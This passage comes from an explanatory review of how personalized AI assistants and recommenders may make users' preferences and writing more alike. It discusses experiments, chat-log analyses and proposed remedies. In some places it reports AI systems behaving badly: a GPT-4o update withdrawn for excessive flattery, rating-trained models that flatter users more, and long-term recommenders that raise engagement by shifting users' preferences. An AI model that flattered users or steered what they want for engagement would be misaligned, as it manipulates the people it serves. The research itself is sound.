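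Willingness then rose in every group, and fastest in the survey-profile group. That group narrowed its gap with the control group by about 0.05 standard deviations a session, so roughly half of the original gap would have remained by the fifth day. At least in these early sessions, a personalized chatbot had less influence on what people said they would do.

The findings on disclosure point the other way. The number of personal details people revealed in their messages grew faster over the days in the memory group than in the control group. The memory group averaged 3.34 details a session, against 3.04 in the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Self-reported disclosure did not differ between the groups. More disclosure should reduce the weight on the population prior, but a tenth more evidence has little effect.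 In the earlier shrinkage example, it would raise the weight on a user's own data after sixteen observations from 0.80 to 0.81.

The researchers also checked whether people would accept bad suggestions. In a task about unusual uses for a household object, neither personalized group accepted more impossible suggestions than the control group, but the memory group accepted slightly more plausible ones, by 0.17 standard deviations. Personalization had no significant effect on people's regret about sharing information, how creepy they found the chatbot, or their confidence in their own abilities.

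After five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts. Comfort with human advisers had fallen in the control and memory groups but not in the survey group. This could matter for homogenization because different people's friends give different advice. If many people replaced their friends with one model, they might get more similar advice. They would also lose contact with some of the people whose influence keeps their preferences different from one another's.

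The study did not test whether people converged on majority preferences. Testing that would have meant asking participants, without the chatbot, how they would handle a set of dilemmas before the first session and again after the last, then comparing how much the answers varied within each group. Greater willingness to follow advice could make people more alike if everyone received similar advice, or less alike if the advice was tailored to each person.

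Experiments on persuasion have a related difficulty. Akbulut and colleagues describe work by Matz and others in which messages matched to a reader's personality were more persuasive than generic ones, and a study by Hackenburg and others in which personalization added little compared with factors such as model size. In both cases, the researchers personalized the argument, but a system could give every user a different argument and still lead them all to the same conclusion. To preserve the differences between users, an assistant also has to adapt what it recommends to each of them.

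### Behavior after the assistant is gone

These experiments show clearly that a system can change what people rate or write while they use it, but they show much less about what people do afterward. The rating experiments ended once participants gave their ratings, and the survey about social media followed the writing task in the same session. Agarwal and colleagues had each participant write all four texts either with suggestions or without them. A fifth text with the suggestions switched off would have shown whether Indian participants returned to their usual style.

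This matters because users in the earlier calculation stayed different only if their underlying preferences lasted. A slow change in those preferences would be hard to detect. The slower drift in that calculation reduced their spread by at most about 5% a round. If preferences follow a bell curve and can be measured without error, a study would need about 3,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference in spread. The largest group in any of these assistant experiments had 508 people, so a null result from a study of that size would be weak evidence about whether a population converges over several years of use.

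In a study by Luettgau and others, cited by Akbulut and colleagues, people said they had followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Such advice can have lasting consequences, since a decision to change jobs can affect someone's life for years, whether or not her preferences change. But the people who follow it may still make very different decisions.

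Abdulhai and colleagues also cite Yakura and others, who found that people are starting to use the language patterns of AI models when they speak. Speech is closer to unaided behavior than an accepted draft is, so this suggests that the influence can outlast the interaction. It is harder to tell whether a speaker picked up a pattern from her own assistant, from a colleague's emails or from a script that a model helped to write. If it came from other people's text, a model that adapted perfectly to her would not have prevented her from picking it up.

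## Tests of models and records of deployed assistants

An assistant that influences its users creates a homogenizing loop only if the model also leans toward the majority and the users' changed behavior affects later training. Researchers have studied whether models lean this way by asking people to judge models trained on their own ratings, and by comparing a model's advice with and without a user's profile. They have studied retraining by training copies of a model on feedback from different audiences, and by searching chat logs for changes after a new version was released.

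### Models trained on people's own ratings

For the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people born in 75 countries wrote prompts for a range of chatbots in 2023 and rated the replies, giving about 46 ratings each. Nearly two years later, 530 of them returned for the study reported in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each talked with four versions of Llama, an open model from Meta, side by side and without knowing which was which.

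The generic version had no training on PRISM. The researchers trained the pooled version on everyone's ratings, and the personalized version on the same ratings, each labeled with the participant who gave it. The prompted version had no extra training but received a written description of the participant, which is roughly how commercial assistants use memories. For some participants the description included only their demographics, and for others it also summarized their past choices.

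| Version | Share of participants' first choices after one reply | Rating after a conversation, compared with the generic version (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Both versions trained on ratings beat the generic one, but the personalized version was only 1.5 points ahead of the pooled version. The two also didn't differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first after a full conversation. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what people in general liked.

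Kirk and colleagues suggest that most users benefit from the preferences they have in common. They add that the pooled version may adapt to people without being told who they are, because a prompt contains clues about its writer. GPT-4o adapted to Indian writers in this way in the earlier experiment.

The training method may also have missed some of the differences between people. Like *LoRe*, it represents each user as a mixture of a few shared components, in this case ten, so it can't capture a taste that no mixture of them produces. Half of the weight in its training objective goes to predicting ratings without knowing who gave them. This gives the model a sensible default for new users, but much of the training then concerns what people have in common.

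The average lead also gives little information about unusual users. If one participant in ten gained ten points from personalization and the others gained half a point, the average gain would still be about 1.5 points. Or unusual users might have gained nothing because the method couldn't describe them.

Reply length would be a good place to look for the difference. The two trained versions wrote first replies about 71 characters longer than the other two did, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 1.57. People who wanted short answers were probably in the minority. Kirk and colleagues released their data along with each participant's 2023 description of ideal AI behavior, so researchers could check whether the personalized version wrote less for participants who had asked for brevity. After an adjustment for length, the personalized version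 kept a significant lead over the generic version on average, while the pooled version's lead shrank more. This suggests that the personalized version had learned something about individuals beyond a general taste for longer replies.

The prompted version's poor result is weaker evidence against the memories in commercial assistants. Its replies were the shortest, which explains most of its disadvantage. The researchers also used small models with simple prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the strongest models.

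### Stated preferences two years later

The returning participants also provide some evidence on whether preferences drift. In 2025, 32.3% of them used a language model daily, up from 5.3% in 2023. Yet when Kirk and colleagues showed them their own descriptions of ideal AI behavior from 2023, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Fewer than half changed anything when invited to, and the changes were mostly small. Of the twenty themes the researchers tracked, only the wish for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

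These results are evidence against very rapid change, such as the extreme case in the earlier calculation. But the participants saw their old answers before judging them, which may have swayed them, as the displayed numbers did in the rating experiments. The descriptions also tend to concern traits such as honesty, politeness and neutrality. The woman with the dry sentences could want an honest assistant in both years even if she had come to like brisk emails in between.

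A high rate of agreement doesn't show that the differences between people lasted, either. If each person had moved slightly toward the same default, nearly all of them might still have recognized themselves in what they wrote in 2023. A more informative test would compare how much the descriptions differed from one another in each year, preferably using new descriptions that people wrote without seeing their old ones.

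### Simulated people who resemble one another

Academic researchers usually test personalization on simulated users because real users are expensive. Kirk and colleagues tested this method by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographics, values and stated preferences and having it play that person in the same experiment. Averaged over all participants, its rankings of the four versions were almost the same as the human rankings.

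GPT-4o did much worse at predicting individuals' preferences. After holding its own conversations in a participant's role, it picked that person's favorite version 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. This rose to 40.1% when it read the person's real conversations instead. People's own answers were not fully consistent, but the version they rated highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time.

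Many of these errors probably have nothing to do with majority taste. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first version in its input best in 44.9% of trials and the last version best in only 7.2%. The researchers randomized the order, so this bias would not push the simulated users toward any particular preference.

The conversations are better evidence of flattening. Kirk and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between what each pair of users wrote on a topic. These distances were so much smaller between simulated users than between real ones that the two sets barely overlapped. The gap was largest for conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people differed most. GPT-4o made the people it simulated sound alike even when it had a fairly detailed description of each.

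The simulated users did not sound like the average participant, though. They favored general policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work, and avoided abortion, immigration and recent news, which real participants raised. They were also more polished and more agreeable than real people. They drifted toward the model's own habits, which may be far from what most users prefer. The researchers ran the simulator with very little randomness, which may account for some of the sameness. A model that simulates a person poorly might also still be a good assistant for that person.

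Tests of personalization methods on simulated users are less trustworthy when those users are more alike than real people, because the tests rarely include an unusual user. If the simulated students in Puech and colleagues' tutoring study were more alike than real students, for example, the population mean may have looked more useful than it would be in a classroom.

### Advice that narrows around a profile

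A model can also rely too heavily on what it knows about a user. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a profile, with passages retrieved from the user's earlier conversations, and with both.

To measure what they call preference narrowing, they combined 50 personas with 100 requests for advice. For each request, they collected all the options that the models had suggested to any persona, about 20 in total, and marked the ones that would be useful to each persona. They then calculated:

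useful-item recall = useful options in the answer / all options useful to this user

Wang and colleagues report that profiles and retrieved memories worsened preference narrowing by an average of 41.7%. If 12 of the 20 options would help a user and the answer includes six of them, recall is 0.5. A proportional drop of 41.7% would lower recall to about 0.29, or three or four helpful options.

Low recall means a user is missing options, but it doesn't mean she is getting the majority's options. Suppose two users both get the same ten suggestions from a model that has no information about them. With profiles, each gets six, and two of the ten different suggestions they receive between them appear on both lists. The overlap between the lists has dropped from 1 to 0.2, so personalization has made their advice less alike, though each user now gets fewer suggestions.

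Recall also doesn't detect when no model ever suggests the best advice for a user, a failure that would particularly affect unusual users. The list of options contains only what some model suggested to some persona, so the absence of that advice doesn't lower the user's score.

Another measure in the same study comes closer to detecting a pull toward a group's average. For one option and one attribute, such as being a woman, it calculates how often the option is useful to people with the attribute but missing from their answers, then subtracts the same figure for everyone else. If a useful suggestion to ask for a raise is missing for 40% of women and 10% of men, the score for women is 0.3. A model with many high scores would be treating users as typical members of their groups. People within a group would then get more similar advice, while advice would differ more between groups.

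Models vary greatly in how much a user's party label changes their answers. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained several models on preferences labeled as coming from a Democrat or a Republican. They then asked each model the same new political questions under both labels. Mistral-7B gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19% to 24% of the questions, while the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B did so on only 3% to 4%. They trained each model only once, so these figures are rough. The more adaptive model may well be worse for a Democrat on questions where she disagrees with her party, because the label is its only information about her.

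### Feedback that changes the next model

People's ratings can change how a model behaves toward everyone. Kirk and colleagues found that the versions trained on ratings flattered users more than the other two did, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, and acted more like a friend, by 0.63 points, as scored by another model. Participants then gave higher ratings to conversations with more of these traits, even after an adjustment for length. Training another model on the new ratings would probably strengthen both traits, and the ratings of a participant who disliked flattery would again be outweighed by the others' ratings. The researchers warn of this cycle but did not run a second round.

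What developers choose to log also matters. The version that participants wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched their stated favorite only about 30% to 39% of the time. A company that trained on these engagement signals would be using data that differs considerably from its users' stated preferences.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The episode shows that ordinary users' ratings can be used to train a model that millions of people use, but not that those users became more alike or that an earlier model had influenced their ratings.

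Törnberg and colleagues tested more directly how the source of feedback affects a model. They trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans and the other from the reverse. They based the feedback on published results of Pew opinion surveys. For each of 500 questions, the model wrote eight candidate answers, and each simulated user preferred the answer with the most support in her party.

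The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. Over five runs, the two copies gave different answers to 40.9% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. Some of these differences could be random variation, and the study had no pairs of copies trained on the same audience for comparison. But in every run, the copy trained mainly on Democrats chose answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats than the other copy's answers.

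The effect sometimes extended to subjects the feedback didn't cover. When the researchers left a subject area, such as economic policy, out of the feedback and tested the models only on that area, the two Qwen copies still disagreed on 33.7% or 39.8% of the questions, depending on the wording of the prompt. The effect carried over less consistently in the other models.

However, the simulated audiences were far more uniform than real ones because the experiment gave every member of a party the preference of that party's majority. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans prefer answer A to answer B. In a real audience of nine Democrats to one Republican, 57% of people would prefer A. In the experiment, every Democrat would choose A and every Republican would choose B, so 90% of the feedback would favor A. Democrats who prefer B would therefore be missing from the data before training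 begins.

Sorting in the real market also appears much weaker than 90 to 10. Törnberg and colleagues cite their earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. The largest gap between the parties was 19.9 percentage points. With two models and equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a gap of that size would give each model an audience split roughly 60 to 40. The researchers describe their 90-to-10 audiences as a stress test, not an estimate of how people sort today.

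### Separate audiences and pooled feedback

In a smaller test with one run per condition, Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. The share of questions on which the two copies disagreed fell from 31.9% with separate feedback to 16.9% when half was pooled, and to 3.8% when all of it was. They see pooling as a way to prevent political fragmentation. It also means that an unusual user who switched to the other model would get nearly the same answers, because both models now reflect the population as a whole.

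Separate models wouldn't necessarily protect her either. Suppose opinions have a variance of 1 within each party, and the two party averages are −1 and 1. The total variance is then 2. If each party's model reduces the variance among its own users to 0.5 and pushes the party averages out to −1.2 and 1.2, the total variance is 1.94. People within each party have become much more alike, but a study that measured only the total variance would miss nearly all of this change.

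The same paper also simulates what might happen over many rounds, separately from its training experiments. In the simulation, 5,000 users choose among four models according to political fit, and each model then moves toward the average feedback from its own users. Small initial differences between the models can grow, because each attracts a more distinct audience and then learns from it. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that models no longer learned from their own audiences, most of the divergence disappeared.

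Whether differences between models grow in this simulation depends on how sensitive users are to a model's politics, how quickly models learn, and how strongly developers hold models to a common baseline. With values consistent with the experiments, the differences grow in some cases but not in others. The simulation measures the distance between models and the makeup of their audiences, so it doesn't show whether users' opinions change.

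Neither the training experiments nor the simulation settles whether feedback that a model has influenced reproduces the model's own leaning. The survey respondents had formed their opinions independently of the models, and the only thing that varied was whose opinions the models learned from.

### A year of chatbot conversations

Researchers could in principle observe the whole feedback loop in a deployed chatbot's logs. Qiu and colleagues, whose formal model of false beliefs was described earlier, searched for signs of it in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They argue that if new versions learn from people whom earlier versions influenced, the ideas in users' messages should become less varied after each new version is released.

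They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation and arranged all of them in a tree, with narrow clusters inside broader ones. Their main analysis kept only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. To compare two concepts, they find the smallest cluster that contains both and divide the size of the whole tree by the size of that cluster. The ratio is 1 for concepts with nothing in common and very large for near-identical ones. They average it over random pairs of concepts from users' messages and put the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

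diversity = 1 − log(average ratio) / log(size of the tree)

In a tree of a million concepts, if the smallest cluster shared by each pair held a thousand concepts, the ratio would always be a thousand and diversity would be 0.5. Diversity would be 1 if all the concepts were unrelated and 0 if they were all the same.

Averaging before taking the logarithm makes the measure very sensitive to repetition. Suppose one concept, such as an upcoming election, makes up a tenth of all mentions in that tree and the rest are unrelated. About 1% of pairs are then identical, each with a ratio of a million, so the average ratio is about 10,000 and diversity is only 0.33. A news event could therefore lower the score sharply while most conversations stayed as varied as before. Qiu and colleagues removed many conversations that began with the same text and repeated the analysis with other measures of diversity.

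The researchers found that the variety of moral, political and religious concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. When they included all concepts, variety fell for both models. They suggest that users may have learned to take advantage of the chatbot's versatility, which would increase variety. Users may also have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, although the researchers doubt that this explains the difference in moral and political concepts.

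The evidence about new versions comes from a test for a sudden bend in the trend on the day the site switched versions. Three switches had enough data, and the trend in the main measure turned downward at all three. The results for the last GPT-3.5 switch were less consistent, with the trend turning slightly upward on one of the alternative measures.

Qiu and colleagues reason that most other influences on users change gradually, so the new version is the likely cause of a sudden bend. But a new version can differ from the old one in many ways unrelated to learning from users. If it refused more political questions, for example, users' messages about politics could become less varied from that day on, and the change would last. The logs may be evidence that a new version changed what users typed, but they don't include the data OpenAI used to train each version, so they can't establish that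 users' earlier messages had changed the model.

The mix of users could also have changed, so the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for each person's identity, language, conversation length and several other factors. All six measures fell after version switches, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline in the main measure, which drew on just 181 users, was not significant (p = 0.07).

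This analysis tracks the range of each person's own conversations, which does not measure homogenization. The analysis of all messages together can't separate that range from the differences between users.

Even a clear fall in both would reflect the subjects people raised, not the opinions they held. Two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate mention many of the same concepts, so the measure would treat them as similar. It would also not detect a change in the style of emails from the woman with the dry sentences, which could change completely while the emails covered the same business as before.

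Qiu and colleagues call their findings early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity fell after new versions arrived. They also found that diversity tended to fall with use among heavy users and rise among light ones. They think the rise may have occurred partly because people who found the chatbot's answers repetitive or unhelpful were more likely to stop using it.

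## Ways to weaken the loop

Developers have the most control at the end of the loop, where they decide what to log and what to train on. They have less control over how much a draft influences the user who receives it, and the least over whether the user's tastes change. Researchers have proposed remedies at each of these points but have tested most of them only in simulations.

### Recording what the system showed

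A log of accepted drafts is hard to interpret unless it also records what the system offered. Chaney and colleagues advise companies to log at least some information about the recommender alongside users' behavior, to help separate its influence from users' preferences. The most useful detail is the probability that the system would show each item. Developers can then divide each observation by that probability, a correction called inverse-probability weighting, so that reactions to rarely shown items count for more.

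Suppose an assistant can offer a brisk draft or a dry one, and picks the brisk one at random 90% of the time. The woman with the dry sentences sends 40% of the brisk drafts she gets, because rewriting takes time, and 80% of the dry ones. Over 100 emails, the log would look roughly like this:

| Draft | Shown | Accepted | Probability of being shown | Accepted ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 90 | 36 | 0.9 | 40 |
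| Dry | 10 | 8 | 0.1 | 80 |

The raw counts suggest that she prefers brisk drafts by more than four to one, but the weighted counts correctly show that she is twice as likely to accept a dry draft. With two drafts and one user, dividing the number of times she accepted each draft by the number of times she saw it gives the same answer. The weights become useful when a developer fits one model to many users and items, and the probability of an item being shown varies.

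Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, compare recommending a film to giving a patient a drug, because in both cases we see only the result of the treatment given. They tested the weights on a complete set of film ratings. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, with low ones underrepresented, and used these to judge two flawed sets of predictions. The first set predicted five stars for many films that users had given one star, and the second predicted five for many films that users had given four, a much smaller mistake. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026, but the unweighted estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better. The weighted estimates matched the true errors.

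*Recommendations as Treatments* also deals with users who choose which films to rate. Chaney and colleagues point out that when the log records choices instead of ratings, the developer wants to predict the user's own selectiveness. The weights should then remove only the recommender's influence.

The correction makes estimates less stable. Accepting a ninth dry draft would have raised the woman's weighted count from 80 to 90, while accepting one more brisk draft would have added only 1.1. If the assistant showed dry drafts 1% of the time, one acceptance would count as 100. If it never offered them, weighting could not show that she liked them.

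### Keeping some exposure random

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) uses an example of two film viewers to show why a recommender needs to keep trying other options. One viewer likes drama and horror, and the other likes drama and science fiction. The recommender happens to show both a drama first, and both rate it highly. It infers that they like drama and keeps recommending it, so it never learns how their tastes differ. Picking films at random would soon reveal the difference, but most of the recommendations would be poor.

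Randomizing a small share of responses is a compromise. In the email example, everyone who likes brisk drafts would get a dry one a tenth of the time so that the assistant could find the few people who prefer dry ones. An unwanted draft is a larger burden than an unwanted film in a list, because the user has to rewrite the draft or ask for another.

Krauth and colleagues weight each observation by the inverse of the probability that the recommender would show that item, given what it had inferred about users at the time. In several simulated environments with repeated retraining, this improved predictions more than earlier corrections did. It could also reduce homogenization where the feedback loop had caused it. This is consistent with a preliminary trial by Chaney and colleagues, who gave no figures. Neither study tested the weights on users of a live system.

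Methods based on inverse-probability weighting are widely used, according to *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024), but they remove the bias only if the probabilities are right. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) called estimating them in complex settings an open problem. A recommender that draws from a short list can record each item's exact probability. A language model has only a tiny chance of producing any particular email word for word, so a developer would have to group drafts by features such as tone and length. The weights would not correct for features the developer did not record.

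### When the preference itself has changed

Weighting adjusts how much each of the user's reactions counts, but it can't undo a change in the reactions themselves. Suppose that after a year of brisk emails, the woman accepts 70% of brisk drafts and 60% of dry ones. With the same 90–10 split, the log contains 63 accepted brisk drafts and 6 accepted dry ones, which the weights turn into 70 and 60. Those figures accurately describe what she accepts now, but weighting this year's log can't recover last year's 40 and 80.

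One of Krauth and colleagues' proofs assumes that users' responses to a given recommendation stay the same over time. They suggest that a developer could instead fit a model in which preferences vary with time. Such a model would follow the woman's new taste more closely but wouldn't restore her old one. The developer could tell from a log of the first year that her reactions had changed, but not whether the assistant had caused the change.

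Even the first year's figures don't show what she would have written without a draft, since she accepted some brisk ones only to save time. Finding out would require the assistant to sometimes offer no draft. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) gives weights for comparing results with and without a recommendation. The developer divides results with one by the probability of recommending, and results without one by the probability of not recommending. The weights matter if the assistant withholds drafts more often for some emails than for others. If it mostly withheld them for notes to colleagues, an unweighted comparison would confuse the effect of the draft with the effect of the recipient.

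Withholding drafts at random also produces text that the assistant hasn't directly influenced, which developers could use for training. But people would sometimes have to do the work they wanted the assistant to do.

### Training data from unusual users

Castro and colleagues simulated a system in which each new model took the previous version's outputs as its population prior. Preferences had a variance of 1, everyone used the assistant, and explaining a preference always took the same effort. Without intervention, the outputs became more and more alike. The researchers then replaced part of the prior in every round with fresh human data. The outputs kept a variance of 0.57 when 1% of the prior came from people with the most extreme preferences, but only 0.05 when 50% came from people around the mean.

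The added data directly account for very little of this difference. On a bell curve, the most extreme 1% of people contribute about 8% of the variance and the middle half contribute about 7%. Most of the difference must come from how the model and its users respond. A model that has learned that very unusual preferences exist gives more weight to an unusual user's instructions, so she has more reason to keep giving them. Data from the middle mostly repeat what the model produces by default.

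The variance of 0.57 doesn't measure whether users got what they wanted. About 60% of the outputs were still at the default, compared with about 80% when the added data came from the middle. In this model, an assistant also pulls outputs toward any cluster in its prior, so data from the extremes may push some moderately unusual users' outputs further out than those users would like.

Developers would also have to identify unusual users. Text written without the assistant is a better source for this than logs of assisted writing, which make these users look more ordinary than they are. Castro and colleagues cite a finding by Dohmatob and others that adding real data from the extremes of the distribution restores performance only if the data cover the part that was lost.

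The simulation considers a single trait, but people have many. If there were 100 independent traits, about 63% of people would be among the most extreme 1% on at least one. A developer would need to sample separately for each trait, since people who are unusual in one way may be ordinary in others.

Developers can also bring distinctive text into training by giving more weight to each user's own data and by including the work of people who gave up on the assistant and wrote without it.

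They can also make the prior wider than the population's distribution of preferences, so that the model overestimates how common unusual preferences are. Castro and colleagues find that if everyone uses the assistant, a moderately wider prior reduces users' average loss. Users with unusual preferences gain the most because they have to explain less. Those with common preferences lose little or nothing, since most of them accept the default and tell the assistant nothing.

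This advantage could disappear in a system that infers everyone's taste from noisy behavior. In the earlier shrinkage example, one observation with a noise variance of 4 gave a user at 2 an expected squared error of 2.72. Raising the assumed prior variance from 1 to 4 would reduce her error to 2, but it would raise the error for an exactly average user from 0.16 to 1 and the average error over all users from 0.8 to 1.25. Widening the prior is therefore more attractive when users state their preferences than when the system has to infer them.

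### Making preferences easier to state

Fewer users would settle for the default if explaining what they want took less effort. Custom instructions, for example, save effort because a user writes them only once. Castro and colleagues show that when everyone uses the assistant, outputs are more varied if communicating with it takes less effort.

With repeated retraining, making instructions easier to give helps more if it is done early. As outputs become more alike, the model's prior narrows and the model gives less weight to what users tell it. For an instruction with a noise variance of 0.25, as in the earlier comparison with recommenders, the shrinkage formula gives a weight of 0.8 when the prior variance is 1, 0.5 when it is 0.25, and 0.04 when it is 0.01. If the prior variance reaches zero, instructions have no effect, so making them easier to give no longer helps.

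Castro and colleagues prove that if the effort of communicating preferences falls quickly enough, the outputs can regain all of the variety in users' preferences, even though communicating always takes some effort. They also prove that if the effort falls too slowly and there is a limit to how unusual anyone's preferences can be, the outputs may become identical after a finite number of rounds, even though the effort is approaching zero. They do not estimate how fast a company would have to improve its product.

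A complete and permanent collapse seems unlikely, because chatbots can follow an explicit request for an uncommon style and developers can go back to older data. But a milder version is plausible, in which the assistant keeps returning to brisk emails and the woman eventually stops correcting it. Easier communication helps only if the model uses the information well. In the earlier test of Llama, a written description of each participant did not make the replies more popular.

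The researchers suggest concentrating improvements on users with the most unusual tastes. In their simulations, variety declined more slowly when communication was easier for these users than for everyone else. Companies have a commercial reason to focus on common tastes instead if most of their customers share them.

### Penalizing shifts in preference

The remedies so far don't change the system's objective. But some recommenders learn to maximize engagement over a long period, and they may be able to increase it by changing what people like. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note that some preferences are easier to satisfy, for example because more content is available for them. A system could therefore gain engagement by shifting people toward those preferences.

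"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" proposes estimating how a recommender will change users' preferences before releasing it. The method trains a model to predict how preferences will develop, using past records of what users saw and chose. It then simulates the new recommender and scores the items users pick in three ways: by their preferences at that moment, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. An ordinary recommender maximizes only the first score, while one penalized for shifting preferences maximizes the sum of all three.

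The table gives the results for simulated users. The short-term recommenders consider only the next choice, and the long-term ones plan ahead.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, ordinary | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, ordinary | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
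| Short-term, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender was the most engaging, but the items users picked had no value to them when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty reduced its engagement by about 30% and raised the other two scores considerably. The higher sum is not independent evidence that users were better off, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize it.

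These results depend on the researchers knowing how users' preferences really change. When they trained with the learned model of users instead, the penalized recommender still reached 15.52. The learned model overestimated the harmful recommender's sum, predicting 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, but it ranked the two recommenders correctly. It would therefore be more useful for comparing designs than for deciding whether one is safe.

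Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that changing users' preferences would be rewarded. All the simulated users started with similar tastes, so the simulation doesn't test whether a penalty protects unusual users. Shrinkage could also cause the penalty to work against these users. If a system has seen one observation from a user whose real preference is 2, it may estimate her initial preference as 0.4. A penalty measured from 0.4 would then count her real taste as an unwanted change.

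A simpler alternative is to make the system plan less far ahead, but the short-term recommender in the table also moved users away from their initial preferences. An assistant with no incentive to change users' tastes can still make their emails more alike by offering a convenient default.

### The choice of reference preference

A penalty on change needs a reference point. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives for systems whose users' preferences can change, and find a weakness in each. The main reference points they consider are what the user initially wanted, what she would have come to want without the system, and a preference that designers treat as correct, such as what she would endorse on reflection.

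Initial preferences are the easiest to define, but relying on them can prevent people from changing their minds. In one of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns what a user, Charlie, wants at the start. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging them even though he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining may not help, because someone kept in the same state may express the same preference again.

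Serving initial preferences can also change people. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that helped him become a poet would turn him into someone who no longer wanted to be one.

Using the preferences people would have developed without the system as a baseline leaves room for natural change, but nobody can observe these preferences directly. A company could withhold a writing assistant from a random group and see how their style developed. This would show how people change on average, but applying that average to an unusual user would again treat them as typical. People in the group would also receive emails that others wrote with assistants, so assistants would still have some influence on their style. The baseline is also a poor target for systems meant to change people for the better,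 such as a tutor, which fails if its students turn out as they would have without it.

Relying on the preferences people endorse on reflection allows for learning. The assistant could show the woman an old email and a new one, explain how her style had changed, and ask which she wanted. But the designers would have to decide what counts as adequate reflection, and a year of brisk emails might have influenced her answer. Her answer could also depend on how the assistant asked, since people's ratings move toward a number shown on the screen.

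Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids choosing among a person's possible preferences. The system may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences she could have. This rules out any influence she would regret under one of those sets, but it may leave the system unable to act. If her earlier self would rather have no draft than a brisk one, and her later self would rather have no draft than a dry one, the assistant could not offer either on its own. It might be able to offer both side by side if reading them took little effort.

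These difficulties matter less on her first day with the assistant. Her initial preference is still her current one, and there is no reason to think she would reject it on reflection. A brisk draft is wrong by all three standards, so uncertainty about how to judge later changes in her preferences is no reason to leave the early error uncorrected.

### Convergence worth keeping

Some overlap between people with similar tastes is desirable, which is why Chaney and colleagues used ideal recommendations as their baseline. People can also become more alike by learning. Someone writing her first formal leave request might well be glad to learn what managers expect, even if it makes her writing more conventional, and a shared format saves readers time.

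A defender of the default could add that the woman who writes dry sentences accepted the brisk email because it saved her ten minutes. On this view, it is reasonable to accept less variety in exchange for easier work.

When a user accepts a brisk email draft that saves her ten minutes, her choice shows that she preferred it to writing her own, not that she wanted to write like everyone else. An assistant that knew she wanted a dry draft could have saved her the same ten minutes. Her choice may also affect other people, because her accepted draft can make the next model's default look more popular than it is.

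Convention can justify a brisk email if clients find it easier to read. But a model that writes briskly only because most users do has no evidence about this client or this writer. If clients don't care, the writer loses her style for no benefit.

A developer could give the model more information about each user, which would partly separate useful convergence from convergence caused by the model's lack of information. In Aridor and colleagues' simulation, when the recommender had exact information about everyone's tastes, the remaining overlap came from items people had good reason to share. A writing assistant could be tested similarly by comparing drafts written with and without samples of the user's unaided writing, and asking both the user and her readers to judge them. If the samples led to drier drafts than the assistant's brisk default, and she preferred those drafts while her readers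 were equally happy with them, the default would have been useful only because the model lacked information about her style.
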